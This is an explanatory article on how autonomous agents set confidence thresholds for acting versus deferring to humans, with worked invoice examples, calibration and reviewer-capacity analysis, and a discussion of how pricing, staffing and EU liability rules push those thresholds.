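# Action thresholds for autonomous agents under pressure to raise throughput

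## When an agent should act and when it should defer

An autonomous agent is a software system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as paying a bill or removing a post, without a person approving each one. Organisations seldom let such a system act on every case. Usually the system gives each case a numerical score for its confidence that the action is correct, and acts alone only if the score reaches a cut-off called the *action threshold*. Otherwise it *defers*, or escalates, by handing the case to a person or stopping to ask. With a lower threshold, the system finishes more work alone but makes more mistakes.

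The choice between acting and deferring predates current agents. Early machines for reading printed characters could either name a character or reject it and send it for a second scan or to a human inspector. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for rejecting characters in 1957. His later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes the tradeoff between errors and rejections under that rule. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Computer scientists have since studied the same choice as selective classification and, where the fallback is a human expert, as learning to defer. Agents built on language models face it at every step. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) point out in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent that calls a tool or commits a change has thereby chosen not to ask.

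A common case is a company that uses software to read and pay its suppliers' invoices. Most invoices are easy to read, but some are crumpled or badly scanned, and a small misreading can be expensive. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) gives the example of 1,250.00 being read as 12,500.00. For each invoice, the software either pays immediately or sends the document to a clerk, who checks the amount against the scan.

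*Throughput* is the number of invoices completed in a given time, and *coverage* is the share that the software pays on its own. The *average error* is the error rate across all the invoices it pays on its own. The *marginal error* is the error rate among the invoices just above the threshold, and it is higher because these are the least certain of the invoices the software pays. *Calibration* is how closely the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it is calibrated, it correctly reads nine in ten of the invoices it marks 0.90. *Review capacity* is the number of deferred invoices that the clerks can check properly in a day. They can exceed it only by checking each invoice less carefully.

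### The rule

Let p be the probability that the software has read an invoice correctly. Write c_w for the cost of a wrong payment and c_l for the cost of a deferral, which is mostly the clerk's time. A correct payment costs nothing, so paying at once has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Deferring costs c_l whatever p happens to be. Paying is therefore the cheaper course, or at least no dearer, when

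(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a wrong payment costs $100 to correct and a check costs $10, an agent should pay without checking only when it is more than 90% confident that the payment is correct. This threshold rises to 99% if a mistake costs $1,000 and falls to 50% if it costs $20. Because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, the ratio can also be calculated from the threshold. A company that sets its threshold at 90% is acting as if a mistake costs ten times as much as a check, whether or not anyone there believes that. Ten is the company's *implied cost ratio*, the cost of acting wrongly relative to the cost of asking needlessly that would make the observed threshold the right one.

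DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that no other threshold does as well when confidence is calibrated. If the threshold is a little too low, the software pays some invoices whose expected loss exceeds the cost of a check, and raising the threshold saves money on each of them. If it is too high, clerks check invoices whose expected loss is smaller than the cost of the check. Chow had already reached the same result in a slightly more general form, with separate costs for an error, a rejection and a correct reading. He also showed that, for any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer cases.

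The rule assumes that all mistakes cost the same and that the clerk is always right, and real deployments often break both assumptions. A misread total and a misread product description have different costs, and Lonkar concludes that a single threshold across all the fields of a document is not generally the best one. If review leaves a share r of cases wrong, deferral costs c_l + r × c_w, and the condition for asking becomes p < 1 − r − c_l/c_w. A clerk who still gets one invoice in twenty wrong lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85. If the reviewer is inaccurate or expensive enough, the threshold falls to zero and asking is never worthwhile.

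### A thousand invoices a day

Suppose 1,000 invoices arrive each day, and the software's confidence scores are calibrated and spread evenly from 0.80 to 1.00. Suppose also that clerks make no mistakes, a check costs $10, and a wrong payment costs $100. The threshold then determines how many invoices the clerks check, how many wrong payments go out, and the total daily cost of both.

| Threshold | Paid alone | Deferred | Errors | Average error | Marginal error | Cost per day |
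|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 250 | 750 | about 6 | 2.5% | 5% | $8,125 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 500 | 25 | 5% | 10% | $7,500 |
| 0.85 | 750 | 250 | about 56 | 7.5% | 15% | $8,125 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 10% | 20% | $10,000 |

Each doubling of output quadruples the errors, because there are twice as many payments and the average payment is twice as likely to be wrong. The exact square comes from the even spread of confidence, and a system whose confidence bunches near 1.00 would show a different curve. Chow proved that under the best rule, whatever the spread, the first few rejections remove a lot of error and each further reduction takes more rejections than the one before.

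The decision should rest on the marginal column, which people rarely look at. At a threshold of 0.90, a manager who audits the paid invoices finds that 5 percent are wrong, but the invoices that a lower threshold would add are wrong at least 10 percent of the time. At 10 percent, the expected loss on an invoice already equals the cost of checking it, so the audited rate doesn't justify a lower threshold, even though it can look low enough to. Going down to 0.80 doubles output by adding 500 payments, of which 75, or 15 percent, are wrong.

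Deferral also gives clerks mostly invoices that the software has read correctly. Of the 500 sent to clerks at a threshold of 0.90, 425 had been read correctly. Chow made the same point about character readers, where rejecting doubtful characters also discards many readings that would have been right.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes the risk-coverage curve, which plots average error against coverage (the share of cases the system handles), as a complete performance profile of such a system. A threshold picks one point on that curve. In practice, people often pick the point without setting penalties for errors or deferrals, by demanding a maximum average error or a minimum coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that setting a penalty for deferrals, capping the average error and fixing the coverage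 all lead to the same solution, a cut-off on the risk of the individual case, with a coin toss if necessary for cases exactly at the cut-off.

A target for average error doesn't show whether the agent's least certain payments are worth checking. In the invoice example, a limit of 5 percent average error is equivalent to a threshold of 0.90, where the marginal error is 10 percent. If a wrong payment costs $100, that threshold is right, because the expected loss at the margin equals the $10 cost of a check. If a wrong payment costs $1,000, the company accepts an expected loss of $100 on each of its least certain unchecked payments to save $10.

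### When reviewers run short

So far each check has cost $10, regardless of how many there are. Now suppose the clerks can check at most 500 invoices a day. With 1,000 invoices arriving each day, a threshold of 0.90 exactly fills their capacity. If the business grows to 2,000 invoices a day, the same threshold sends 1,000 to the clerks. They can check only half of these, so the backlog grows by 500 a day. After two working weeks it holds 5,000 invoices, which would take the clerks ten days to check.

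If the company wants to stop the pile from growing without hiring anyone, it has to lower the threshold until only 500 invoices fall below it. With 2,000 invoices spread evenly from 0.80 to 1.00, that threshold is 0.85. The software now pays 1,500 invoices alone, at an average error rate of 7.5 percent, and the errors rise from 25 to about 112. If the company had doubled its clerks along with its invoices and kept the threshold at 0.90, there would have been 50 errors, so the other 62 or so come from the shortage of clerks.

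The effective cost of deferring has risen, while the cost assigned to a wrong payment has stayed the same. When the clerks are full, sending them one more invoice means that another, with a 15 percent chance of being wrong, goes unchecked. A clerk's attention therefore effectively costs $15, not the $10 on the payroll. With $15 as the cost of deferring, the rule gives a threshold of 0.85, the same one that the shortage forced. A limit on staff thus has the same effect on the threshold as a higher cost of deferring. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) deals with cases where no one can put a price on deferral but people can only process deferred cases so fast, and it traces this version of the problem to Chow's 1957 paper too.

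A threshold of 0.85 is the best available when the company can make 500 checks a day, but this does not mean that 500 is the right number of checks. Each extra check would save $15 and cost $10, so the company should hire reviewers until the threshold is back at 0.90. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), an organisation with more actions than its reviewers can check either buys review capacity or accepts the loss. A manager who treats the headcount as fixed has accepted the loss without noticing.

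A daily limit also simplifies real queues, where work arrives in bursts and deferring an invoice does less harm on a quiet morning than on the last day of the month. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets the harm from deferral depend on the state of the queue, so the best threshold changes with the queue and is lower when the queue is long.

A third way for the clerks to cope, besides letting the pile grow or sending fewer invoices to it, is to spend less time on each invoice. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a reviewer who chooses how long to look at each AI-written draft. A longer review catches more errors, with diminishing returns, but delays everything else in the queue. As the model's penalty for waiting rises, a draft must be riskier to get any review, so more drafts go out unreviewed, and the drafts that are still reviewed get less time. The shorter reviews are more troublesome in practice,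 because a log of thresholds and deferrals would not show them.

In the invoice example, suppose the threshold stays at 0.90 with 2,000 invoices coming in, and the clerks check 500 of the 1,000 deferred invoices properly but approve the other 500 unread. If they choose at random which to check, they approve 75 misread invoices, on top of the 50 that the software paid alone. That makes 125 errors, somewhat worse than the 112 from openly lowering the threshold, because a lower threshold reserves the clerks' attention for the invoices most likely to be wrong. Yet the recorded figures would not show the change, since the threshold is still 0.90 and the software still defers half its cases.

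### A better model, a lower threshold, or a check that has stopped working

Suppose the volume returns to 1,000 and the supplier releases a better version of the software, with calibrated confidence spread evenly from 0.90 to 1.00. At the old threshold of 0.90, the new version pays all 1,000 invoices. Output doubles, while the average error stays at 5 percent and the marginal error at 10 percent. The old version could also have paid all 1,000 with a threshold of 0.80, but its average error would have been 10 percent and its marginal error 20 percent.

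Coverage rises from half of the cases to all of them in both of these histories, so counting payments cannot tell them apart. They can be distinguished by the error rate among cases just above the action threshold or, if that is unavailable, by the average error at equal coverage.

Even in the good history, wrong payments rise from 25 to 50 a day at the same error rate, because the software now pays invoices that clerks used to check. The company could instead use the improvement to reduce errors. With the threshold at 0.95, the new version would pay 500 invoices a day, as many as before, and make about 12 errors instead of 25. But at $100 a mistake and $10 a check, that would cost $6,250 a day, compared with $5,000 for letting the software pay everything. As long as those two costs stay the same, the threshold stays the same under the rule, and the whole improvement goes to increasing output.

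A failed human check can cause as many errors as a lower threshold. If the clerks approve every invoice the old software defers at a threshold of 0.90, they miss all 75 misreadings in the 500 deferred invoices. With the 25 misreadings in the invoices paid without review, that makes 100 errors, the same number as at a threshold of 0.80, and the clerks' wages are an added cost. The remedy depends on which problem has occurred. Someone can raise a lowered threshold again, but fixing a failed check takes more people, fewer deferrals, or a different task for the clerks.

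Measuring how often reviewers make corrections helps show whether they are checking the output. In the example, they should be correcting 15 percent of what they see. If they correct only 2 percent, either the software is much more accurate than its stated confidence implies or they are not looking. Lonkar argues that a human checkpoint is no evidence of safety until someone has measured what it catches, and recommends recording how often reviewers let known machine errors through and how often they "correct" output that was right.

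### Confidence that is out by five points

All the arithmetic above rests on calibration. Suppose the software overstates its confidence by 0.05, so that an invoice marked 0.90 is really an 0.85 case. Nobody touches the threshold. The software nevertheless pays every invoice with a true probability above 0.85, which means 750 payments and 56 errors where the company expected 500 and 25. Overconfidence is a lower threshold under another name. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju give the general form: a bias of μ turns a threshold of τ into one of τ − μ, and the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. An underconfident system wastes the clerks' time. (The thresholds that language models apply without any instruction also differ widely from one model to the next, as the same study found.)

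A constant bias in confidence is benign, since anyone who knows its size can subtract it. It is worse when confidence ranks cases in the wrong order. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold is certain not to lower accuracy when no band of confidence contains cases that are more accurate, on average, than the cases above it. If a band violates this condition, there is a range in which a stricter threshold discards good actions and keeps worse ones.

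In Doku's experiments with film ratings, confidence based on the number of past observations worked well when data was scarce, for instance about a new user. When tastes had changed over time, it violated the condition as often as deferring at random did. Signals that took account of recency, or of disagreement among several models, cut the violations from three to one or two. Invoice-reading software could easily have the same problem. If a supplier with ten years of invoices on file changes its layout, confidence based on those ten years will be high for just the invoices that the software now misreads. Moving the threshold does little about this, so the company needs a different measure of confidence.

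Chow found a way to test confidence scores. If they are calibrated, the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone, without identifying any mistakes. The calculation multiplies each small change in the share of rejected cases, as the threshold moves, by the marginal error at that point, then adds up the results. For the invoices at a threshold of 0.90, it predicts errors in 2.5 percent of all arrivals, or 25 a day. If an audit then finds 56, the confidence scores are wrong.

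Audits also have limits when errors are rare. Lonkar calculates that a company needs about 2,995 independent cases in a row without an error to be 95 percent sure that the error rate is under one in a thousand. A hundred invoices on one supplier's template are closer to one independent case than to a hundred. To measure the marginal error, the company must find that many independent cases in a narrow band just above the threshold, where there may be few.

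### Twenty steps in a row

Agents increasingly carry out tasks with many steps, where a mistake at any step can spoil the result. An error rate that looks tolerable for a single action can therefore make a long task likely to fail. If a task has 20 steps and each succeeds independently with probability 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 0.82. At 0.95 per step, the probability falls to about 0.36.

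An agent is more likely to finish a long task without an error if it asks for help along the way, but each request interrupts someone. If a 20-step task has the same spread of confidence as the invoices, and a person always gets the deferred steps right, a threshold of 0.95 leads to about 15 interruptions and an 88 percent chance of finishing without an error. At 0.90, there are about 10 interruptions and the chance falls to 60 percent. At 0.80, the agent never asks and finishes without an error one time in eight. None of these results is attractive, which partly explains why the pressure on thresholds is greatest in long tasks.

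Because these figures assume independence, an agent that repairs its own slips will do better than they suggest, and one that builds on an early slip may do worse. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same formula to chains of agents that pass work to one another. If each handover loses 3 percent of what the user wanted, a chain of five loses 14 percent and a chain of ten loses 26 percent. They also model the cost of leaving a share of actions unreviewed when errors can spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors do not spread, the best policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the harm from an action exceeds the cost of reviewing it. If errors do spread, partial review can be best when a single action does less harm than a review costs. Leaving some actions unreviewed then lowers the total cost, but the last ones left unreviewed add the most harm. The model is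 only a sketch, and according to the book, no one has estimated its parameters. It also treats all actions as equally risky, so it can inform how much to review but not which actions to review.

An agent in the middle of a task, unlike the invoice reader, can also carry on for a while before deciding whether to defer. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) works out when a small language model should hand over to a larger one partway through an answer. At the last step, the small model should hand over if its chance of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the larger model's reliability, γ is the cost of the handover and L is the cost of a wrong answer. This is Lonkar's rule for the fallible clerk in different notation. At earlier steps, the cost of the remaining work is a reason to hand over immediately, but the next step will also provide evidence about whether things are going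 well, which is a reason to wait. The best policy is still a threshold, but one that changes from step to step.

Shaikh's main result also concerns calibration. A practical policy's shortfall from an ideal one is bounded by the error in its running estimate of success. Better calibration therefore helps more than a cleverer rule for when to hand over, and the most damaging failure is a run that goes wrong while the estimate stays high, since no reasonable threshold will stop it. A first test on coding problems, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model handed over to a 7-billion-parameter one, confirmed two of three predictions made in advance. Handing over midway beat waiting for the finished answer at equal cost, and the running estimate became better at telling good runs from bad ones as the answer grew longer. The test used one constant threshold, so it does not show how much a step-by-step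 threshold would add.

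## How pricing, pay and liability move the threshold

The company in the invoice example paid for every mistake and every check itself, so the threshold that cost it least was also the cheapest overall. Deployers often don't bear all of these costs. A vendor may collect a fee for each case its agent completes, while other people bear most of the harm when the agent gets one wrong. The *private share of error cost* is the part of that harm that falls on whoever sets the threshold.

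Write v for what the deployer earns on each case the agent completes alone, and s for the private share. Acting brings in v and carries an expected loss of (1 − p) × s × c_w. Deferring costs c_l, or whatever part of it the deployer pays. Acting is the better choice for the deployer when

v − (1 − p) × s × c_w ≥ −c_l, which rearranges to p ≥ 1 − (v + c_l)/(s × c_w).

With no fee and full liability for the harm (v = 0 and s = 1), this reduces to Chow's rule. A higher fee or a smaller share of the harm lowers the threshold. If acting forfeits income, as when Meta bans a paying advertiser, v is negative and the threshold rises.

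Suppose a handoff costs $2, a wrong action does $20 of harm, and the client pays the vendor $1 per completed case. The threshold that counts all costs is 1 − 2/20, or 0.90. The fee doesn't affect this threshold because it only moves money from the client to the vendor. If the vendor sets the threshold, bears a tenth of the harm, or $2, and pays nothing for handoffs, which go to the client's staff, it will prefer a threshold of 1 − 1/2, or 0.50. The agent would then act even when it was as likely to be wrong as right.

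Suppose 1,000 cases have calibrated confidence spread evenly from 0.50 to 1.00. At a threshold of 0.90, the agent completes 200 cases and gets 10 wrong, and the harm and handoffs together cost $1,800. At 0.50, it completes all 1,000 and gets 250 wrong, which costs $5,000. Lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 raises the vendor's income, after it pays a tenth of the harm, by $320, from $180 to $500, but adds $3,200 to the total cost.

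| Who sets the threshold | Earned per completed case | Share of harm borne | Paid per handoff | Preferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all costs | $0 | all | $2 | 0.90 |
| Vendor | $1 | a tenth | $0 | 0.50 |
| Vendor | $1 | half | $0 | 0.90 |
| Vendor | $1 | all | $0 | 0.95 |
| Firm with its own agent and staff | $0 | a tenth | $2 | 0 |

A vendor paid per case would be slightly too cautious if it bore all the harm, since handoffs cost it nothing, so the fee alone does not make a vendor reckless. The last row, which has no fee and no vendor, is the worst of the five. In that row, a firm that pays its staff in full but bears only a tenth of the harm from its mistakes would never have the agent ask a person.

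### Paid by the resolved conversation

This kind of fee is easiest to see in customer service. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey in which 23 percent of companies building AI products charged by outcome, up from 18 percent six months earlier. The best-known example is Fin, an agent that answers customers' questions by chat, email and phone. Its maker, Intercom, renamed itself Fin in 2026, a month before Salesforce agreed to buy it for about $3.6 billion (MarTech, *Salesforce acquires Fin, formerly known as Intercom*).

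The client pays $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies that the answer helped, and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. If a frustrated customer simply leaves, the conversation therefore counts as resolved and the client pays for it. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person, the client pays nothing.

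The client pays nothing when Fin's last message was a clarifying question that the customer ignored, because a clarifying question doesn't count as an answer. But if a customer asks for a person, and the client has set Fin to collect some information first, the conversation still counts as resolved if the customer then stops replying. Velasco (2026), in *Pricing por resultado en IA*, gives the waiting period as 24 hours and objects that the client pays the same whether the customer closed the window satisfied or fed up. Velasco compares the vendor to a referee who is paid for certifying that there was a result.

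Intercom cancels the charge if the customer comes back to the same conversation for more help. In the formula, this refund works as a small fine for mistakes. If every wrongly answered customer came back, the vendor in the example would lose its $1 fee on top of its $2 share of the harm, and its preferred threshold would rise from 0.50 to 0.67. If only half came back, the threshold would be 0.60. For the threshold to reach 0.90, the vendor would have to lose $10 on every mistake, but refunding the $1 fee brings its loss to at most $3.

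The client can also influence the threshold, and it has reason to raise it. It pays the fee when Fin resolves a conversation and pays its own staff when Fin doesn't. If the fee is $1 and a handoff costs $2, letting the agent act saves the client only $1, so a client that bore all the harm would want a threshold of 0.95. Clients can write their own escalation rules for Fin, and Sher advises them to do so if they want to avoid paying for frustrated customers. How far the fee lowers the threshold in practice depends on how many clients change the default settings.

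In March 2026 Intercom began charging clients for some handoffs, which had all been free. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) explains that clients were using Fin for work such as billing disputes and subscription changes, where their own policies required a person to confirm the last step. Fin gathered the facts and did most of the work, but Intercom earned nothing. A handoff that the client has written into a procedure now costs $0.99, the same as a resolution, so Intercom no longer gains by keeping people out of those cases. It still earns nothing from ordinary escalations, where Fin can't answer or the customer asks for a person, and an action threshold matters most in those cases.

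A vendor that charges per resolution can have reason to chase resolutions even when its margins are thin. Much of the cost of a conversation is probably the computing behind the answers, which the vendor has already paid for by the time the agent could hand over, so the fee is still worth collecting. Rike and Buchanan report that when Intercom launched Fin at $0.99 per resolution, it expected each one to cost $1.21. Fin's margins have since reached the level usual for software, according to its chief executive.

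Fin's average resolution rate was 67 percent in March 2026. It had reached 76 percent by 10 September, when Salesforce (2026) announced that it had completed the purchase. The rate measures coverage and includes assumed resolutions, so it would rise with a better model, a lower threshold or more customers giving up. Neither company published an error rate, so we can't tell how much each of these contributed to the nine-point increase. A client could learn more by sampling the conversations in which Fin was least sure of its answer, or by counting "resolved" customers who later phoned.

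Zendesk, a rival, waits longer before it counts a resolution. Under the pricing it introduced in August 2024, 72 hours must pass without activity, and an AI evaluation must find the answer relevant. Zendesk doesn't charge for conversations that fail the evaluation or go to a person. For chat on its advanced product, Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* gives a default wait of only two hours after the first message, which leaves an unhappy customer little time to return. These resolutions cost $1.50 if the client buys them in advance and $2 otherwise, according to Tutova (2026), in *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*.

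In November 2026 Zendesk announced a plan that changes the incentive more deeply. Tutova reports that clients on it pay from $0.99 per resolved issue, whether an AI agent, a person or both resolved it. The vendor earns the same either way, so v drops out of its calculation and it gains nothing by keeping a case it should pass on. The client also pays the fee either way, so a client that bears all the harm weighs only the $2 of staff time against the risk of a mistake, which gives a threshold of 0.90. The plan is still in early access. Zendesk also still judges each outcome, so Velasco's complaint about that applies here too.

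### Rewarding what can be counted

Economists studied this problem long before companies charged for software by the conversation. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered a worker with two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher paid by test scores. Scores are easy to measure but curiosity and clear thinking are not, and a bonus for scores draws effort away from teaching those qualities.

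Their model gives the best bonus rate for the measured task when the other goes entirely unmeasured. It is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. (The full expression also divides by a term for the worker's dislike of pay that depends on luck.) Suppose effort on each task is worth 1 and the ratio of the two Cs is 0.8. The expression comes to 0.2, so the employer should offer a fifth of the bonus that would be right if the second task didn't exist. In the extreme case, where the tasks compete fully for the worker's attention and the measured one is worthless without the other, the best bonus is zero and the worker should get a flat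 wage. That result assumes people who will do a decent amount of work without a bonus.

For a customer-service agent, closing conversations is easier to measure than answering correctly. Under the theory, the reward for resolutions should therefore be weaker, or correctness should be measured better, which is roughly the aim of evaluating each conversation.

But the sign of C₁₂ is disputable here. Engineers who improve the underlying model may raise both the number of resolutions and the quality of the answers with the same work. C₁₂ would then be negative, and paying for resolutions would also encourage quality. Intercom makes essentially this argument when it describes its pricing as aligned with its clients' interests. The argument holds if the next resolution comes from a better model, but the two goals conflict if it comes from a lower threshold, and the invoice is the same in both cases.

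Robert Shumsky and Edieal Pinker modeled the choice between acting and deferring in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services* (2003). Their gatekeeper, such as a family doctor or help desk worker, sees each case first and either treats it or refers it to a specialist. The harder the case, the less likely the gatekeeper's treatment is to work. If the firm could see everything the gatekeeper sees, it would set the level of difficulty at which to refer. Usually it can't observe how hard a case was or how able the gatekeeper is, so it has to influence the decision through pay.

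Shumsky and Pinker show that a bonus based only on the referral rate does not always produce the best result for the firm, which may also need to pay for the number of customers served. A gatekeeper on a flat salary has a reason to refer too much, since someone else then does the work, while one paid only for treated cases has a reason to refer too little. Fin's original contract paid only for treated cases, and the March 2026 change partly reduced the incentive to refer too little by also paying for handoffs that the client had asked for in advance.

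The comparison doesn't hold after a failure. A patient whose treatment didn't work will often come back, so the failure shows up in the doctor's record. But a customer who has given up on a chatbot may never contact the company again, and the rules for assumed resolutions count that silence as a resolution.

### Klarna's two-thirds

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, fits the last row of the earlier table better than the vendor's row. It ran its own AI assistant and paid its own customer-service costs, so it was tempted by savings on staff. In February 2024 Klarna announced that the assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, according to Customer Experience Dive. Chats took less than two minutes to resolve on average.

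That year Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told shareholders that the assistant was doing the work of 700 employees. Finextra adds that Klarna's whole workforce had fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company did not replace people who left, and that Siemiatkowski hoped to reduce it to 2,000. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year.

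In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Siemiatkowski, changed course, telling Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. Klarna began testing a pool of remote workers who could log in when needed, much as drivers do for Uber. The details suggest a smaller change than giving up on AI and rehiring the staff it had replaced, which is how many people read it. Fortune (2025) reports that, apart from taking on these freelancers, Klarna was still not replacing employees who left. PYMNTS describes the pilot as a way to eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna was already hiring through outside firms. Those agents had been there all along, and Heise's *After AI offensive* points out that customers never had to rely on AI alone.

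The assistant handled two-thirds of chats in its first month and still handled two-thirds of inquiries in 2025. Klarna spent more on the people who take the cases the assistant passes on but, as far as coverage can show, did not raise its action threshold. By early 2026 the assistant was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. That is a fifth more than the 700 of two years earlier, though growth in the number of customers could account for the increase.

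Klarna also reported a 25 percent drop in repeat issues since the launch, although its chief executive admitted that quality had fallen. These can both be true, because counting repeat contacts catches answers that failed to solve the problem but misses customers who were treated curtly or stopped trying. If Klarna was watching repeat contacts and staff costs, it would have underestimated the share of error costs that it bore itself.

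### Drift toward the limit

Siemiatkowski explained that cost had weighed too heavily over time, and he did not blame any single bad decision. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described this kind of slide in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), drawing on disasters such as Bhopal, Chernobyl and the sinking of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

Rasmussen described an organisation as operating within three limits, beyond which it goes bankrupt, overloads its staff or becomes unsafe. Managers ask for efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and workers find easier ways to do the job to avoid overload. Both pressures constantly push the organisation toward the safety limit, which usually exerts no opposing pressure until somebody crosses it. Layered safeguards make this drift harder to notice because a lapse in one layer has no visible effect while the others hold.

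A threshold can drift in this way. In the invoice example, with 1,000 invoices a day, lowering it from 0.90 to 0.89 adds 50 payments and about 5 errors. The average error rate rises from 5 percent to 5.5 percent. An audit of 200 payments has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so it would almost certainly miss the change. After ten such steps, each of which looked harmless compared with the last, the threshold is 0.80 and the software makes 100 errors a day, four times as many as at the start. Meanwhile, the clerks may be reading less closely because they trust the software, and the manager may be relying on the clerks when lowering the threshold.

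Rasmussen's model describes how accidents can develop through drift, but it doesn't predict how fast the drift happens. Almost any failure can look like drift in hindsight, and nobody investigates organisations that cut costs for years without an accident. The model does suggest a practical test for thresholds: comparing today's setting and error rate with those on a fixed date, such as launch day, rather than with last month's.

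### The costs that come back

A vendor that bears a tenth of the harm won't necessarily run its agent at a threshold of 0.50, because markets can raise its private share in several ways.

Reputation is probably the most powerful. Say the client's account is worth $10,000 to the vendor in future profit, and one wrong action in 1,250 makes a client leave. Each mistake then costs the vendor another $8 on average, or $10 with its share of the direct harm. The vendor's preferred threshold is then 0.90, the same as the threshold that counts all costs. This works even if the client isn't especially vigilant or quick to leave, and a vendor with more valuable accounts would be more careful still. Business clients are also well placed to check. Intercom lets them open every conversation they have paid for, so a client can read a few hundred and judge whether each was worth the $0.99.

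Klarna's experience partly supports this view. Its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, reversed a well-publicised policy about 15 months after the company announced the assistant's first results, citing customers and the brand. He said it was critical that customers know there will always be a human if they want one. Zendesk's own survey found that 84 percent of consumers want that option, which gives any company selling to them a commercial reason to keep it.

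Contracts can return costs more directly, through refunds, guaranteed accuracy or a promise to cover the client's losses. So can an insurer that sets its premium by the deployer's record of claims. (An insurer that charges everyone the same premium does the opposite, because the insured deployer then has less to lose from each mistake.)

All of these mechanisms depend on someone noticing the error and tracing it to the agent. If clients notice only one mistake in ten, the $8 in the example falls to 80 cents and the vendor's preferred threshold to 0.64. Market discipline should therefore work well for a misdirected payment, which someone will eventually notice is missing, but badly for a wrong answer to a customer who leaves without complaining. It also works better for clients who buy every year than for members of the public who deal with the agent once and did not choose it.

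Another argument against worrying about low thresholds is that too much deferral also does harm. People wait for answers the agent could have given correctly at once, and reviewers spend their time confirming correct answers. A deployer may not bear those costs either. Suppose a public agency bears the full cost of errors but only a fifth of the $2 cost of a handoff, because applicants do most of the waiting. Its preferred threshold is 1 − 0.4/20, or 0.98. In the example with 1,000 cases, that would add about $128 to the total cost, far less than the $3,200 added by the vendor's threshold of 0.50. The gap would narrow or reverse if delay were expensive, as it is for someone who needs a benefit payment to cover the rent.

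In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much of a tool's output people need to check. The study gave four families of language models six kinds of document work from regulated finance, such as extracting the terms of a fund and reconciling accounts. For each tool, Ahuja used half of the cases to set a threshold for skipping review, aiming to leave errors in no more than 1 percent of the output, and then applied it to the other half. When a tool stated no confidence, reviewers had to check all of its output, even though 96 percent was correct, because they could not tell which parts to skip. Asking the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence reduced the share they had to check to 49 percent, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work in a second pass lowered that share to 44 percent, but it took more than twice as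 long as the plain version and kept errors within the limit slightly less often.

A deployer under pressure to cut staff costs can buy a better confidence signal instead of lowering the threshold, which reduces handoffs without allowing more errors. Whether it does so depends partly on how much the errors would cost it, which in turn depends partly on liability law.

### What the new product liability rules cover

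Liability law forces companies to bear more of the cost of the harm their agents cause. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A company that develops an AI agent or sells one under its own brand counts as a manufacturer and is liable for harm from defects even if it was not at fault. It cannot use a contract clause to avoid this liability to the victim, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The directive also removes the old €500 deductible for property damage.

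Member states have to write the directive into national law, and not all will be on time. Januschewsky reports that Austria's draft was open for comment until 12 November, and that five days before the deadline the government had still not put a bill to parliament.

The directive covers injury, psychological harm and the destruction of data that people do not use for their work, but not purely financial losses. This exclusion matters a great deal for thresholds. The maker of a medical or driving system will bear more of the cost when the system acts too readily and injures someone. But the directive doesn't change the vendor's share of the loss when a customer-service agent wrongly refuses a refund or invoice software pays ten times too much. Contracts can shift such losses further from the vendor. ActuIA reports that on 13 October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that if they give an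 AI agent their login details, they will bear any financial losses it causes.

Even for injuries, the victim has to show that the product was defective. A court could well treat an action threshold as part of a product's design, and find a very low one defective because it provides less safety than people are entitled to expect. It is less clear who would be liable if the client had lowered the threshold using a setting the vendor supplied.

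In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove fault-based claims, including some for losses that product liability does not cover. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for its return, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU's AI Act already provides a full set of rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

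## Language models choosing whether to act or escalate

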